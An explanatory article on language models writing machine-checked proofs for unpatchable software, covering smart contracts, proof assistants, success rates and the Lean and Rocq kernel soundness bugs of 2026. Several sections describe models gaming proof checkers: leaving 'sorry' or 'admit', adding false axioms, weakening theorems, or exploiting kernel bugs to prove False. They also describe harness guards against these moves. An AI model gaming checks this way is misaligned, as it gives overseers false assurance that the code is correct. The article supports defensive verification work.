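# AI-generated formal proofs for software that cannot be patched after deployment

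## Unpatchable software and what a machine-checked proof claims

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property for every input the statement covers. Testing checks only a sample of inputs, so it can miss faults. For decades only specialists used formal verification, because people had to write the proofs by hand. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel verified in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Large language models have sharply reduced this labor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, describes a language model writing a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had earlier taken the same researcher several months.

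Proofs that are easy to produce matter most for software that nobody can correct after release. Its makers can't ship an update when somebody finds a bug, as the makers of a phone app can, so a proof before release is one of the few protections available to them.

### Code that nobody can correct

A smart contract is a program that a blockchain stores and runs, often to hold and move money. On Ethereum, developers usually write contracts in a high-level language such as Solidity. A compiler translates this code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes. Once a developer has deployed bytecode to an address, nobody can change it there. *Upgrading smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains that users therefore need not trust the developer to leave the rules alone, but that the developer may be unable to fix a faulty contract.

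A US appeals court had to define immutable software in 2024, when it ruled on sanctions against Tornado Cash, a service that pools and shuffles many users' deposits to make them harder to trace. *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) quotes the ruling, which separates "mutable" contracts, which a person or group manages and may change, from "immutable" ones, which nobody can alter or remove. A mutable contract can become immutable, but the court called that step irreversible.

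Aztec Labs retired Aztec Connect, a system for private transactions on Ethereum, in March 2023 and gave up its administrative keys. According to *Explained*, an account of the case by the security firm Halborn, this made any flaw in the contract impossible to fix. In June 2026 an attacker found a flaw and withdrew about $2.1 million. Aztec Labs told The Defiant, a news site, that it could not pause or upgrade the contracts or reverse the transactions. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) reported that within four days somebody took roughly $2 million more from another immutable Aztec product, which the company had retired in 2022.

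Both Aztec thefts exploited faults in the way a contract checked zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of cryptographic data that shows a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. (It differs from the machine-checked proofs of formal verification, though a contract may depend on both.) To check one, the contract needs a verification key, a set of constants fixed by the developer, and a mistake in those constants is as permanent as a mistake in the code. In Groth16, a common zero-knowledge scheme, two of the constants must differ. If they are equal, the contract can accept forged proofs from the day it is deployed, even if all its code is correct. QuillAudits, an auditing firm, traced one theft to a contract with this error. Rekt's *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reported that FoomCash lost $2.26 million through it and that attackers drained a second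 service, Veil Cash, in the same way.

Code and constants that are correct at deployment can also become unsafe later. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that BN254, the elliptic curve behind Tornado Cash's zero-knowledge proofs, "should now be treated as insecure". *Assume it's cooked* (White) reports that they did not disclose the weakness or the cost of an attack. Justin Drake separately said there was a "material chance" that somebody would drain Tornado Cash with a single forged proof. Nobody can patch its contracts, which held about $491 million, so the foundation told users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. Two other privacy tools that rely on the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million. The foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe,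 according to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026).

BN254 also shows how slow it is to replace standard cryptography. Many libraries adopted the curve when it was rated at 128 bits, meaning that the best attack should need about 2¹²⁸ steps. *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, puts it at no more than 100 bits. Ethereum has a built-in operation for the curve, and replacing it takes a hard fork, a change of rules that the computers running the network must adopt together. *Why BN254, and when to switch off it* (2026) gives this as one reason the curve was still the default in 2026. Another is that computations on the main alternative are about 50% slower. In physical devices, a manufacturer may write the first code a chip runs into memory that nobody can rewrite, and a card or sensor in the field may never connect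 to anything that could update it. Millions of devices can therefore keep following an old standard after a committee has revised it.

### Degrees of immutability

Many contracts can be upgraded after deployment, most often through a proxy. Users send their calls to a proxy contract, which stores the data, such as balances, and the address of a second contract that contains the logic. For each call, the proxy uses the `delegatecall` instruction to run the second contract's code on the proxy's own data. To upgrade the contract, whoever has the power to do so writes a new address into the proxy. The bytecode of both contracts stays unchanged, but users' calls now run a different contract's code. A proof about the old logic contract remains correct, but it no longer concerns the program that handles the money.

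Other designs allow smaller changes. In the strategy pattern, a fixed main contract calls replaceable "satellite" contracts for certain functions, so the main contract alone does not determine what happens to a user's funds. A developer with no upgrade mechanism can still deploy a corrected contract, copy the balances to it and persuade everyone to move. This works only if the old contract still holds its money and its users notice the change.

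According to OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern*, part of the documentation for a widely used upgrade tool, the power to upgrade can belong to a single address, a wallet that needs several people's signatures, or an organisation whose members vote. Some contracts instead have a pause switch, which lets its holder stop withdrawals or other functions but not repair anything. A time-lock forces a delay between approving a change and executing it, which gives users who dislike the change time to leave but also holds up urgent fixes.

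Each of these powers can also be stolen or bought. On Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode, someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens and passed a vote to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The operators paused the network, and the attacker got away with $1.8 million, according to White in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The attack did not require a bug in the applications' code. A project therefore takes a risk whether or not it keeps an upgrade key.

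### A token transfer and its proof

A specification formally states what a program must do or must never do, and under what assumptions. For a single function it usually has two parts: a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. Computer scientists write these as a triple, {P} code {Q}, in a notation that goes back to Tony Hoare's work in 1969. The triple means that if P holds before the code runs and the code finishes, Q holds at the end.

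A token contract is a convenient example. It keeps a table of balances, one number for each address, and lets the holder of an address send tokens to another:

```
function transfer(address to, uint256 amount) external {
    require(balance[msg.sender] >= amount);
    balance[msg.sender] = balance[msg.sender] - amount;
    balance[to] = balance[to] + amount;
}
```

Here `msg.sender` is the address that made the call. The `require` line aborts the call if the sender has too few tokens, and the EVM then undoes any change the call has made. The type `uint256` holds whole numbers from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1.

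A transfer should neither create nor destroy tokens. Let T be any whole number, and let Σ balance stand for the sum over all addresses. The property is then this triple:

{ Σ balance = T and T < 2²⁵⁶ } transfer(to, amount) { Σ balance = T }

In the proof, s is the sender, r is the recipient and a is the amount. The table of balances is b₀ before the call, b₁ after the subtraction and b₂ after the addition.

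1. The check. If b₀(s) < a, the call aborts and the table is still b₀, whose sum is T. Otherwise b₀(s) ≥ a, and the next steps can use that fact.
2. The subtraction. The table b₁ equals b₀ everywhere except at s, where b₁(s) = b₀(s) − a. The check guarantees that this number is not negative. One term of the sum has fallen by a, so Σ b₁ = T − a.
3. The addition. The table b₂ equals b₁ everywhere except at r, where b₂(r) = b₁(r) + a. No balance is negative, so the single balance b₁(r) is at most the whole sum, T − a. Hence b₁(r) + a is at most T, which is below 2²⁵⁶, and the result fits into a `uint256`. One term has risen by a, so Σ b₂ = (T − a) + a = T, which is the postcondition.

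The argument covers every sender, recipient and amount, including transfers from an address to itself. When r and s are the same address, the last line reads the balance that the previous line has already lowered, so the two changes cancel. If the function instead read both balances first and wrote them back afterwards, this guarantee would be lost.

So far the proof covers only one call. Suppose that the contract gives all T tokens to one address when it starts, and that `transfer` is the only function that writes to the table. Then the sum starts at T and every operation keeps it there, so it is T after any sequence of calls. A property that holds at the start and that every operation preserves is called an invariant. If the developer adds a function that issues new tokens, the invariant needs a new proof or a new wording. In *Formal verification of smart contracts made easy*, Dimitrov,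 Permenev and colleagues give a typical requirement of this kind for contracts that hold other people's money: the sum of deposits never exceeds the contract's balance.

### Proof assistants and automated verifiers

A person can check the proof above by reading it. Two families of tools let a computer check proofs instead, and they divide the work differently.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or language model defines `transfer` as a mathematical function from one table of balances to the next, states the theorem and writes a proof in the tool's language. Every step must be explicit. Step 2, for instance, needs the fact that changing one term of a finite sum changes the total by the same amount, which the author must prove or take from a library. A small program, the kernel, then checks every step. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When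 AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that anyone relying on a Lean result needs to trust only this kernel, not the rest of Lean's large codebase. Users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have correctness proofs of their own. Because the kernel checks only the finished proof, the result doesn't depend on whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote it.

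An automated verifier requires less work from the developer. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in, Verus verifies Rust programs, and the Certora Prover works on the bytecode of smart contracts. The developer writes the preconditions and postconditions, and the tool turns them and the code into logical formulas. For `transfer`, the central formula describes a case where the precondition holds, the check passes and the sum afterwards differs from T. The tool passes this formula to a solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, which checks whether any values can satisfy it. If none can, the triple holds. If some can, the solver returns them as a concrete failing case with addresses and amounts. The solver may also run out of time and give no answer.

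This automation needs help with sums. Ethereum has 2¹⁶⁰ possible addresses, far too many for a solver to add up their balances one by one. The usual remedy is a ghost variable, a number S that exists only for the verifier. Whenever the code overwrites a balance, the verifier adds the new value to S and subtracts the old one. The subtraction in `transfer` changes S from T to T − a and the addition changes it back to T, which a solver confirms at once. But the solver now treats S as an ordinary number, so it cannot infer that no single balance exceeds S, which step 3 relied on. The developer must prove this as a further invariant or tell the verifier to assume it. A false assumption here can make the verifier approve faulty code.

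Proof assistants can express almost any mathematical statement and leave users little to trust, but their proofs are long. Automated verifiers spare the author most of the proof, but users must trust the translation into formulas and a large solver. Language models reduce the work in both. Willison (2025) noted that language models make notoriously difficult systems such as Dafny and Verus easier to work with. He was passing on a prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream.

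### From a checked proof to safe software

Suppose that a language model has written a contract together with a proof, a checker has accepted the proof and a developer has deployed the contract for good. The conclusion people want is that the contract is safe. Reaching it takes four premises:

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The model, meaning the mathematical description of the program and its environment that the proof reasons about, matches the code that runs.
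3. The specification rules out the outcomes people care about.
4. The assumptions about the environment hold and go on holding.

Therefore the deployed software will not produce those outcomes.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, so whenever verified software does harm that its proof seemed to exclude, at least one premise was false. Practitioners look for problems in much the same places. In its slides, the Beneficial AI Foundation asks where a system's verification stops, which assumptions its model or specification leaves implicit, and what its trusted base is, meaning everything that must be right for the proof's claim to hold. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin sees AI-assisted verification as path to safer Ethereum code* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, expects AI to make verification practical for critical code but warns of proofs that leave cases out,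 specifications that are wrong, and hardware that leaks secrets through side channels such as timing.

The narrowest of these claims is that a checker accepts only valid proofs. It concerns one program, which in a proof assistant is called the kernel. Kernels are small enough for experts to read closely, although they have had bugs.

The match between model and running code is harder to secure. The proof above treated three lines of Solidity as arithmetic on a table, but Ethereum executes bytecode. In 2023 a fault in the compiler for Vyper, another contract language, produced incorrect bytecode from correct source code, and thieves stole $52 million (Card and Marmsoler, in Bartoletti and Marmsoler, eds., 2026, *7th International Workshop on Formal Methods for Blockchains*). A proof about the bytecode itself does not depend on the compiler, but it needs a semantics, a formal definition of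 what each instruction does. Card and Marmsoler wrote one that covers all current EVM instructions and ran it on 25,000 cases from Ethereum's official test suite. They conclude that it is faithful to the real machine. The tests are good evidence for that, but they cover only a sample of inputs, whereas a proof is meant to cover all of them.

No tool can fully check whether a specification captures what people want, because their wishes are not written in a formal language. The triple for `transfer` guarantees that the total supply of tokens stays constant, but it would also hold for a function that let any caller take any holder's tokens, since theft does not change the total. To exclude theft, the specification must add that a transfer between two different addresses lowers the caller's balance by the amount, raises the recipient's by the same amount, and changes no other balance. *Asking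 the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, argues that if mathematics can express most of what people care about, much of oversight comes down to asking the right question. Language models make checking the specification more pressing. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that they can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. A kernel will accept the weaker theorem, since its proof is valid.

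The premise about the environment can become false years after deployment. For example, a proof that a privacy contract pays out only to people who made a deposit would have to assume that nobody can forge a zero-knowledge proof. That assumption is now in doubt for contracts that use BN254. Even if forgery became possible, the theorem would still be correct and the bytecode unchanged. The owners of an upgradeable contract could move it to another curve, but users of an immutable contract could only withdraw their money before an attacker took it.

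## How language models write proofs that a checker accepts

Language models often get a step wrong in a long proof, so most systems run the model in a loop with the checker. The model writes a proof, the checker returns an error or the goals that are still open, and the model revises. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs this loop and accepts a proof only when the checker reports no errors and no goals remain open.

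### One proof, attempt by attempt

In Lean and Rocq, authors build proofs from tactics, which are commands that close a goal or turn it into simpler ones. A token transfer between two accounts makes a small example. The accounts hold s and r tokens, and a is the amount that moves:

```
theorem transfer_total (s r a : Nat) (h : a ≤ s) :
    (s - a) + (r + a) = s + r := by
  sorry
```

The theorem covers all natural numbers s, r and a. The hypothesis h does the work of the contract's `require` line. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that makes Lean accept the theorem for the moment without a proof, and the model has to replace it. A typical run could go like this:

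1. The model tries `ring`, a tactic that proves equations by rearranging sums and products. It fails. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and the equation is true only if a is at most s. The tactic `ring` ignores hypotheses and cannot use that fact.
2. Lean returns an error with the open goal, an equation that still contains s − a, and the list of available hypotheses, including h.
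3. The model reads this and tries `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers that does use hypotheses.
4. The tactic finds a proof and writes out its logical steps in full. The kernel checks them, no goal remains, and the harness keeps the result.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a harness that runs Claude Code without that manager. Aria gives the agent the name of one lemma (an auxiliary theorem) in a Rocq file. The agent reads the file to find the statement, the definitions and the earlier lemmas, and writes a whole proof. Aria then passes the file to Rocq. If Rocq rejects it, the agent receives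 the failing step, the error message and the open goals, and tries again, up to thirty times. Aria leaves the proof strategy to the agent, whereas earlier systems prescribed how to search for a proof, for instance by having a model predict one tactic at a time.

### Loop invariants and assertions

In Dafny and Verus the solver looks for the proof, and the author helps it with annotations in the code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) names the usual ones: assertions, loop invariants and `decreases` clauses. A loop invariant is an invariant that every pass through a loop preserves. The following Dafny method computes what it costs to pay the same amount a to n recipients:

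```
method BatchTotal(n: nat, a: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == n * a
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
  {
    total := total + a;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code is correct, but Dafny cannot verify it as written. A verifier doesn't run the loop, because n could be any number. After the loop, it can assume only that i < n is false and that the invariants hold. Without an invariant, it has no information about `total`, so it reports that it cannot prove the postcondition.

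Suppose the model now adds `invariant total == i * a`. This holds at the start, where both sides are 0, and each pass preserves it, since i·a + a = (i + 1)·a. Verification still fails because i is at least n when the loop ends, but nothing rules out an i greater than n. When the model adds `invariant i <= n`, the two facts together give i = n, so `total` equals n·a and Dafny accepts the method. Dafny must also prove that the loop ends. A `decreases` clause names a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall forever. Here that quantity is n − i, which Dafny infers automatically.

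Loops like this are common in small benchmarks but rare in verified systems. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust and verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. In an older set of 150 small programs, loop invariants make up about 80% of the lines of proof. The system tasks average 50 lines of proof, one of which belongs to a loop invariant. Most of the rest are assertions and helper lemmas. For example, one function uses a bit shift to compute 2ʷ − 1 for a width w between 32 and 52. Its proof needs two assertions that make Verus reason about individual bits. The first shows that the subtraction cannot go below zero, and the second that the result stays under the promised limit. Still, one loop in the operating system Atmosphere needs 149 lines of invariants.

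The two kinds of tool also give the model different feedback. A proof assistant shows exactly what remains to be proved after each tactic. An automated verifier either reports the condition it could not prove or times out, and a timeout leaves it unclear whether the condition is false or just hard to prove.

### Why an unreliable author can be trusted with proofs

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Ordinary code has no such safeguard, since tests and human reviewers can both miss a mistake. Kleppmann would therefore prefer generated code with a proof to handwritten code, and imagines that programmers will stop reading generated code, much as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces.

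A checker establishes only that a proof proves the statement as written, so it rejects false steps but can accept a proof of a badly chosen statement. Kleppmann recognised this and thought the hard part would become making sure that the proved properties are the ones people cared about. Kleppmann expected writing a specification to remain far easier than writing a proof by hand, and thought that AI could help by translating between formal and natural language. Subtleties might get lost in that translation, which Kleppmann called "a manageable risk".

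Others are more worried about that risk. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a run in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a Claude model describe one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification firm Runtime Verification, call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not settle whether the code is correct. A checked proof verifies only its own formal model and specification, and in a run like this the language model writes both. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees with Kleppmann that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream. But Keles gains little confidence in a system from hearing that it has been formally verified, because people mean many different things by the phrase.

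The disagreement is mostly about who sets the statement to be proved. Kleppmann's argument applies almost in full if a person or an existing standard sets it before the loop starts. If the language model also writes the statement, the checker offers no protection against a wrong one.

### Guards against cheating

Even when the theorem statement is fixed, the loop needs guards, because a model that cannot find a proof may get the checker to accept its output some other way. Three such shortcuts are easy to show on the transfer theorem.

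The model can leave the work unfinished. Lean accepts `sorry` with a warning, Rocq has `Admitted`, and Verus has `assume` and `admit`.

A model can also add an axiom, a statement that the checker takes as true without proof. Suppose the model adds the transfer equation as an axiom for all s, r and a, without the hypothesis h. For s = 3, r = 0 and a = 5, the axiom yields 5 = 3. Lean can derive any statement from a false equation, so the kernel's acceptance of a later proof in the file no longer shows that the theorem is true.

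The model can also change the theorem. If it replaces the hypothesis a ≤ s with a < 0, the proof becomes trivial, since no natural number is below zero. The specification is then vacuous, meaning it holds only because nothing can meet its assumptions. Changing a definition can have the same effect and is harder to spot, because the theorem's text stays the same.

Aria blocks these moves automatically. The harness checks each edit before it is made and rejects any that contains `admit`, `Admitted` or a new axiom that assumes the goal. It also rejects new imports, so a proof can use only the modules already in use. After each turn, it checks that the agent has not dropped or altered any target lemma. To keep the run going without supervision, Aria limits the time each tactic can take and bans shell commands that build the project or delete files, because a faulty build can corrupt the project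 for every later attempt.

Yang and colleagues instruct the model to follow similar rules. It must not change preconditions, postconditions or executable code, use `assume` or `admit`, or add axioms. It also must not tag existing functions as `external_body`, which makes Verus trust a function's specification without checking its body. Because the model may not follow these rules, a separate program also looks for illegal changes to the original file.

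Lean's built-in command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a project that verifies parts of SP1, a system for producing zero-knowledge proofs that a program ran correctly. According to the project's description, the command shows only Lean's standard axioms and no `sorry` for every soundness theorem.

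With such guards in place, the length of a proof hardly matters to the people who rely on it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. To trust the result, a reader only has to read the one-line theorem statement, check the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof assumes nothing beyond the usual axioms. Software specifications are rarely that short. The tasks that Yang and colleagues collected contain 496 lines of specification on average, and those from one controller for computer clusters contain more than 2,000. Someone who wants to know what such a proof guarantees has to understand the whole specification.

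### Success rates

Several groups have measured how often the loop ends in an accepted proof. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested models on 423 specifications in Lean, asking them to write both a program and a proof that it meets each specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them when it could call the checker, search Lean's mathematical library and use up to 50 model calls per problem. Success rose with the number of calls, so the loop itself accounts for much of the result. Splitting the work among several agents solved a wider range of medium-difficulty problems and used fewer tokens, but a single uninterrupted agent did better on the hardest ones. Because few problems remain unsolved, Yao calls for harder tests drawn from modern code.

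An earlier attempt with GPT-4o had proved 20% or less of the Verus tasks in three verified systems. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best combination of model and agent proved more than 80% of the 849 Verus tasks and took an average of 7.2 minutes per task.

Kan and colleagues report the highest success rates. With Claude Opus 4.7, Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. One such lemma can take an expert hours or days. Aria also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages. Earlier systems had proved barely one in eight of the regular-language theorems, and between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted in other collections of Rocq proofs.

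Some of this success may come from memorisation, since Iris has been public since 2015 and a model could have seen many of its proofs in training. The Verus study has better evidence on this point. It included 157 tasks from Atmosphere, whose code went online only in November 2025, after the tested models were released, and the best combination proved 83% of them. It also proved 33 tasks that Atmosphere's own developers had not yet finished, so there were no existing proofs for a model to memorise.

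### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

All these tests start from statements that experts had already written for verification, but most software has no such statements. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the verification company Theorem, used existing fuzz tests instead. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and watches for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each library has one or more entry points, small functions that pass a string of bytes to the library's code. Claude proved theorems about 239 of these entry points in 123 libraries.

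Each theorem has the same form. If B is the compiled program for an entry point, it reads:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, B run on x exits normally.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a proof that a fuzz test never fails excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The theorem covers every possible input, which fuzzing could not do because the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits. The theorem is also hard to get wrong, since the library's maintainers had already decided what the test should do and the language model only had to prove that it never fails.

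The theorem establishes only a weak property. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing satisfies it, unless the fuzz test contains an assertion that compares the answer with the right one. The theorem also covers only the code that the entry point can reach, so the library's other functions may still have bugs.

The proofs are about compiled RISC-V programs (RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions), and Rocq's kernel checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length in its title. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian news report, puts the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

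The 200,000-line seL4 proof covers 8,700 lines of C. By Kleppmann's count, that is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of code. Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, about 900 times as many, and Anthropic's project took a few weeks. At the seL4 team's pace, those proofs would have taken some 18,000 person-years, but this exaggerates the saving because proofs about machine instructions are longer than proofs about C, and nobody needed to keep Claude's proofs short. The seL4 team also proved much more. It showed that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas Claude mostly proved that programs don't crash. Even so, hardly anyone would have paid specialists to write no-crash proofs for 123 existing libraries.

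The attempts also exposed bugs. If some input crashes a program, the theorem is false and the model gets stuck at a goal it cannot prove. That goal often points to the fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In such cases the theorem holds only for the repaired program, so it does not help users who still run the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications that Claude failed to prove, and has invited others to check them.

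Two smaller experiments in the project covered more than crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the zlib format. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal semantics of Python. Python's standard implementation, CPython, has no complete formal definition to compare that semantics with, so the semantics was tested by running the new interpreter and CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. They agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

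The no-crash theorems are about a simplified computer with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux as its operating system. It runs one single-threaded program that contains all its libraries in one file. The proofs therefore don't cover bugs that arise when threads interfere with one another, when a program loads libraries as it starts, or when hardware malfunctions.

The processors in most laptops and servers don't execute RISC-V instructions. A week after Anthropic's report, the security firm Zellic announced a machine-checked proof for a 64-bit x86 program running under Linux, which it believes to be the first to cover such a program from start to finish. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that x86 is much more common than RISC-V but notably harder to model, and that the project combined language models with guidance from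 human experts.

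## Whether the proof checker itself can be trusted

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. Some only waste time, such as a bug that crashes the checker on a valid proof. A soundness bug is worse because it lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. The first premise of the safety argument is that the checker accepts only valid proofs, and this premise fails whenever somebody exploits a soundness bug.

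### A proof of False

Lean and Rocq both have a proposition called `False`, which should have no proof. Any statement follows from it, as from the false axiom in the transfer example, so a kernel that accepts one proof of `False` will accept a proof of any theorem. Suppose that `bug` is such a proof and that `Safe` is a careful definition of what makes a contract safe:

```
theorem contract_is_safe : Safe contract := False.elim bug
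```

If a bug in Lean's kernel lets someone prove `False`, they can use the rule `False.elim` to prove any statement. The kernel would then accept a proof that any contract is correct, including one that sends every deposit to its author. Such a proof contains no `sorry` and need not add an axiom, so checks for those shortcuts can miss it.

The Lean bugs of 2026 were programming mistakes, but a proof of `False` could also come from a flaw in the logic. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, considers that risk small. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he explains that Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that a close relative of Lean's logic can be translated into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would then be a contradiction in the set theory too.

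### Checking a proof in a separate process

A Lean file can contain metaprograms, such as tactics, which Lean runs while it processes the file. A metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can interfere with the kernel's memory even if the kernel has no bugs. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends a separate check with a tool called comparator for any proof that might be malicious. The reference's definition of malicious code includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

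Comparator takes a challenge file containing the theorem statement, a solution file containing the proof, and the user's list of permitted axioms. The user must read and trust the theorem statement, but nobody has to trust the proof. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as data, and runs the kernel on that data in a fresh process. It also confirms that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file and uses only the permitted axioms.

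A second kernel can also check the exported proof. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. The description on Reservoir lists nanoda as optional, and the sample settings leave it off. With those settings, comparator still relies on Lean's own kernel, so it does not protect against a kernel bug that survives the export.

### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026 a researcher working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant used for Aria's results and Anthropic's no-crash proofs.

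In July, Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's kernel failed to reject certain definitions containing stray variables. A metaprogram could use this bug to obtain a proof of `False`, but only from inside the kernel's own process, where it already had more direct ways to fake a proof. Comparator was not affected, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the notes for the release that fixed the bug on 22 July.

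Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof was invalid, but it contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the problem to the way the kernel handled nested data types. In some cases the kernel discarded part of a definition before checking it, and an ill-formed expression in the discarded part could lead to a proof of `False`. Lean's front end does check that part, so an attacker has to use a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

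This bug also got past comparator. Nanoda did not share it, but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The old nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never checked. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the language model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both discoveries came when they did because models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

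Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists one as a soundness bug that affected comparator users. Nanoda rejected the faulty proofs in every case.

Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three further routes to a proof of `False`. Selsam had found these with OpenAI's internal models, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them:

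- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons between expressions and combined them, so its answer to one question could depend on which questions came before. A carefully built file could exploit this. According to Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a page in a public collection of test cases for checkers, the official kernel also accepted the exported proof, so the bug could get past comparator. Nanoda rejects the proof.
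- The kernel gave a wrong answer about a type where it should have rejected the expression, and this switched off a later safeguard. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof too, so turning it on would not have helped. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a third kernel, does not have the bug.
- Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for Lean programs, used a counter that could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a false proof in the official kernel. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

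All three need a deliberately constructed input, so a developer who writes ordinary proofs is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. The risk is greater for someone who accepts a proof from a stranger. The risk from a language model working in a loop is somewhere between the two. The model may not be trying to cheat, but the loop keeps whatever the checker accepts, and the Collatz case shows that AI-assisted work can produce an invalid proof that two kernels accept.

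### More kernels, and a verified one

Lean's developers posted a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it. A quick fix protects only proofs checked afterward, and some of the bugs were not new. The official kernel had the comparison bug in versions from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0.

Lean's developers also responded by making independent checking easier. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check` exports a whole project and checks it again in a sandbox with the official kernel. Its `--paranoid` option adds four more kernels and a copy of the official one that stops when its memory becomes corrupted (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

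Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He thinks the real problem is that Lean and Rocq build complicated features, such as nested data types and recursive functions, into the kernel. Proof assistants in the HOL family start from a few simple axioms and derive these features outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, but acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

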